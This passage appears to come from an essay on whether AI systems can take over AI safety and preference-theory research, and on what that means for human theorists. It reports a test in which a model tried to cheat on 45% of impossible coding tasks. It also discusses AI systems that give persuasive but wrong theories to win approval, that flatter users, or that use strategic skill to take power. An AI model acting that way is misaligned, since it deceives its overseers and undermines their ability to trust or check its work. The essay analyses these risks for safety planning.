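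Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree about what counts as success. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that these are common in safety research because nobody can safely test a dangerous system by releasing it. Capabilities researchers, by contrast, can usually measure what they want to improve.

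Preference theory includes both easily checked tasks and fuzzy ones. An AI might find a proof like Armstrong and Mindermann's, and a mathematician could check it in minutes. But someone had to decide that a planner and a reward function were a sensible way to describe a person. That decision is fuzzy, and so is the choice between two readings of Mary's wish that she didn't want cake.

Human theorists make mistakes on such questions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI may also make errors that no human would, so reviewers wouldn't think to look for them.

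Copies of one model are also likely to make the same errors. Suppose ten papers each support a theory, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is at least 1 in 5. Ten human theorists also share assumptions, but probably fewer than ten copies of one model do.

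An AI might also appear to solve a problem that has no solution. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. A programmer can discover such cheating by running the code. But if people asked an AI for the correct account of reflective preference and no single correct account existed, it might still give them a persuasive one, and they would have no similar way to tell that it was wrong.

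Approval is an especially poor guide to whether a theory of reflective preference is correct. Many such theories say that a person should endorse the result after thinking about it. An AI that had learned to win approval could write a theory that people endorsed because it was appealing, and their endorsement would then look like evidence that the theory was correct.

These are arguments, not experimental results. They suggest that people will have trouble telling when AI systems have become better than humans at philosophy, but they don't show that the systems will be worse.

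### Speeding up the abilities that safety needs

If AI systems are better at improving scores than at conceptual work, safety researchers could try to make them better at conceptual work. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue for something like this. They think it is safer to hand all safety research to a less capable system, so they want AI to become able to take it over earlier, relative to when it reaches more dangerous capabilities. Such a system would have to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions. They acknowledge that trying to build it might speed up AI in general.

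Wei Dai has proposed improving AI systems' strategic judgement instead. A system with good judgement might recognise that it didn't understand alignment or philosophy well enough to build a more powerful successor safely, and could then help persuade people to pause. Dai notes that this works only if the system is already aligned, because better strategy would also help a misaligned system take power.

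Critics reply that the same weaknesses hold back both safety research and capabilities research. A system that reasons badly when nobody can check the answer will do poorly at both philosophy and choosing which experiments to run. Kirgis and colleagues' trial supports this, since bad judgement ruined two projects that were mostly ordinary machine learning. A company that fixed the problem for philosophy would probably also make its system better at capabilities research.

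Narrow improvements have also led to broader ones before. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their mathematics. Asking models to think step by step, which seemed like a small trick, improved their answers on many subjects and helped to inspire today's commercial reasoning models.

The effect on safety depends on how much the abilities AI needs for safety research overlap with those that make it dangerous. Suppose AI will be able to take over safety research from humans in five years and will become dangerous in six. Humans produce one unit of research a year until AI takes over the work, after which AI produces ten a year. The table compares this with two cases in which researchers make AI capable of safety research a year sooner. The last column assumes that the AI's research is too unreliable to use, so humans keep producing one unit a year.

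| Case | Takeover | Danger | Safety research if AI's work is reliable | If it is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate acceleration | 5 years | 6 years | 15 units | 6 units |
| Abilities partly overlap | 4 years | 5.5 years | 19 units | 5.5 units |
| Abilities overlap completely | 4 years | 5 years | 14 units | 5 units |

With these numbers, the plan is worthwhile if it brings danger closer by less than about 11 months and people can rely on the AI's research. If they can't, any acceleration does harm. The critics expect reliability to be the harder condition to meet, because current systems can still be dishonest or flatter their users. They would rather work directly on making AI trustworthy, which is also necessary for AI to take over the research.

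Supporters can answer that skill at philosophy is less useful for building AI than most abilities. The critics partly accept this but doubt that anyone can improve an AI's skill at philosophy without improving its other reasoning. They say they would reconsider if someone showed that a method had improved one narrow ability and couldn't be used to improve others.

Some supporters also argue that they are unlikely to help companies much, because companies have already found the easy improvements. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve, unless companies have overlooked it or have no use for the improvements.

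### What automation does to the value of a theorist

If AI systems will soon do preference theory well, a theorist who starts today only makes the results arrive sooner. Human work on a theory that would take people until 2040 adds little if an AI could produce the theory in 2031 and nobody needs it before then. This matters most for people who need several years of training.

But AI can also make a theorist more valuable by doing only part of the job. Suppose a result takes 100 days: 20 to frame the question, 60 to read the literature and work out the proofs, and 20 to judge whether the result means what it seems to mean. If AI does the reading and proofs almost instantly, the theorist needs only 40 days per result and produces 2.5 times as many.

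But an extra theorist isn't necessarily worth 2.5 times as much, because everyone else in the field speeds up too. With square-root returns, the extra theorist is worth about 1.6 times as much (√2.5). With logarithmic returns, the value doesn't change, since k ln(2.5n) has the same slope as k ln n.

The next table also allows for the chance that AI soon does the whole job, treating the theorist's work as worthless in that case.

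| Returns | Value of an extra theorist if AI does only the middle part | Chance of full automation that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.5 times as much | 60% |
| Square-root | 1.6 times as much | 37% |
| Logarithmic | The same | There is no gain to cancel |

The calculation undervalues theorists' work in one way, because their early work can still help if AI later takes over the research. When Chen and colleagues removed the automated researchers' survey of earlier work, the share of possible improvement on sycophancy that the automated researchers achieved fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the result is only suggestive. But preference theory has a very small literature, and a few good papers could give future AI systems much more to start from.

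It also matters which skills a theorist has. Someone who is mainly good at long proofs competes with AI on the part of the work that is easiest to check. The skills more likely to gain value are turning a vague question about reflection into a precise one and noticing that a correct proof starts from a bad definition. Chen and colleagues expect a similar division of labour in experimental safety research, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, AI systems searching for methods, and people refining those methods.

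Automation will probably affect machine learning sooner, because so much of the field's work is aimed at improving a measurable score. If AI systems did as much work as 10,000 extra researchers in a field that already had 10,000, an additional human would add 50% less with logarithmic returns and about 29% less with square-root returns. Preference theory would stay as neglected as before until AI systems could do it too. Automating machine learning would also bring powerful AI closer, so preference theorists would have less time to finish their work.
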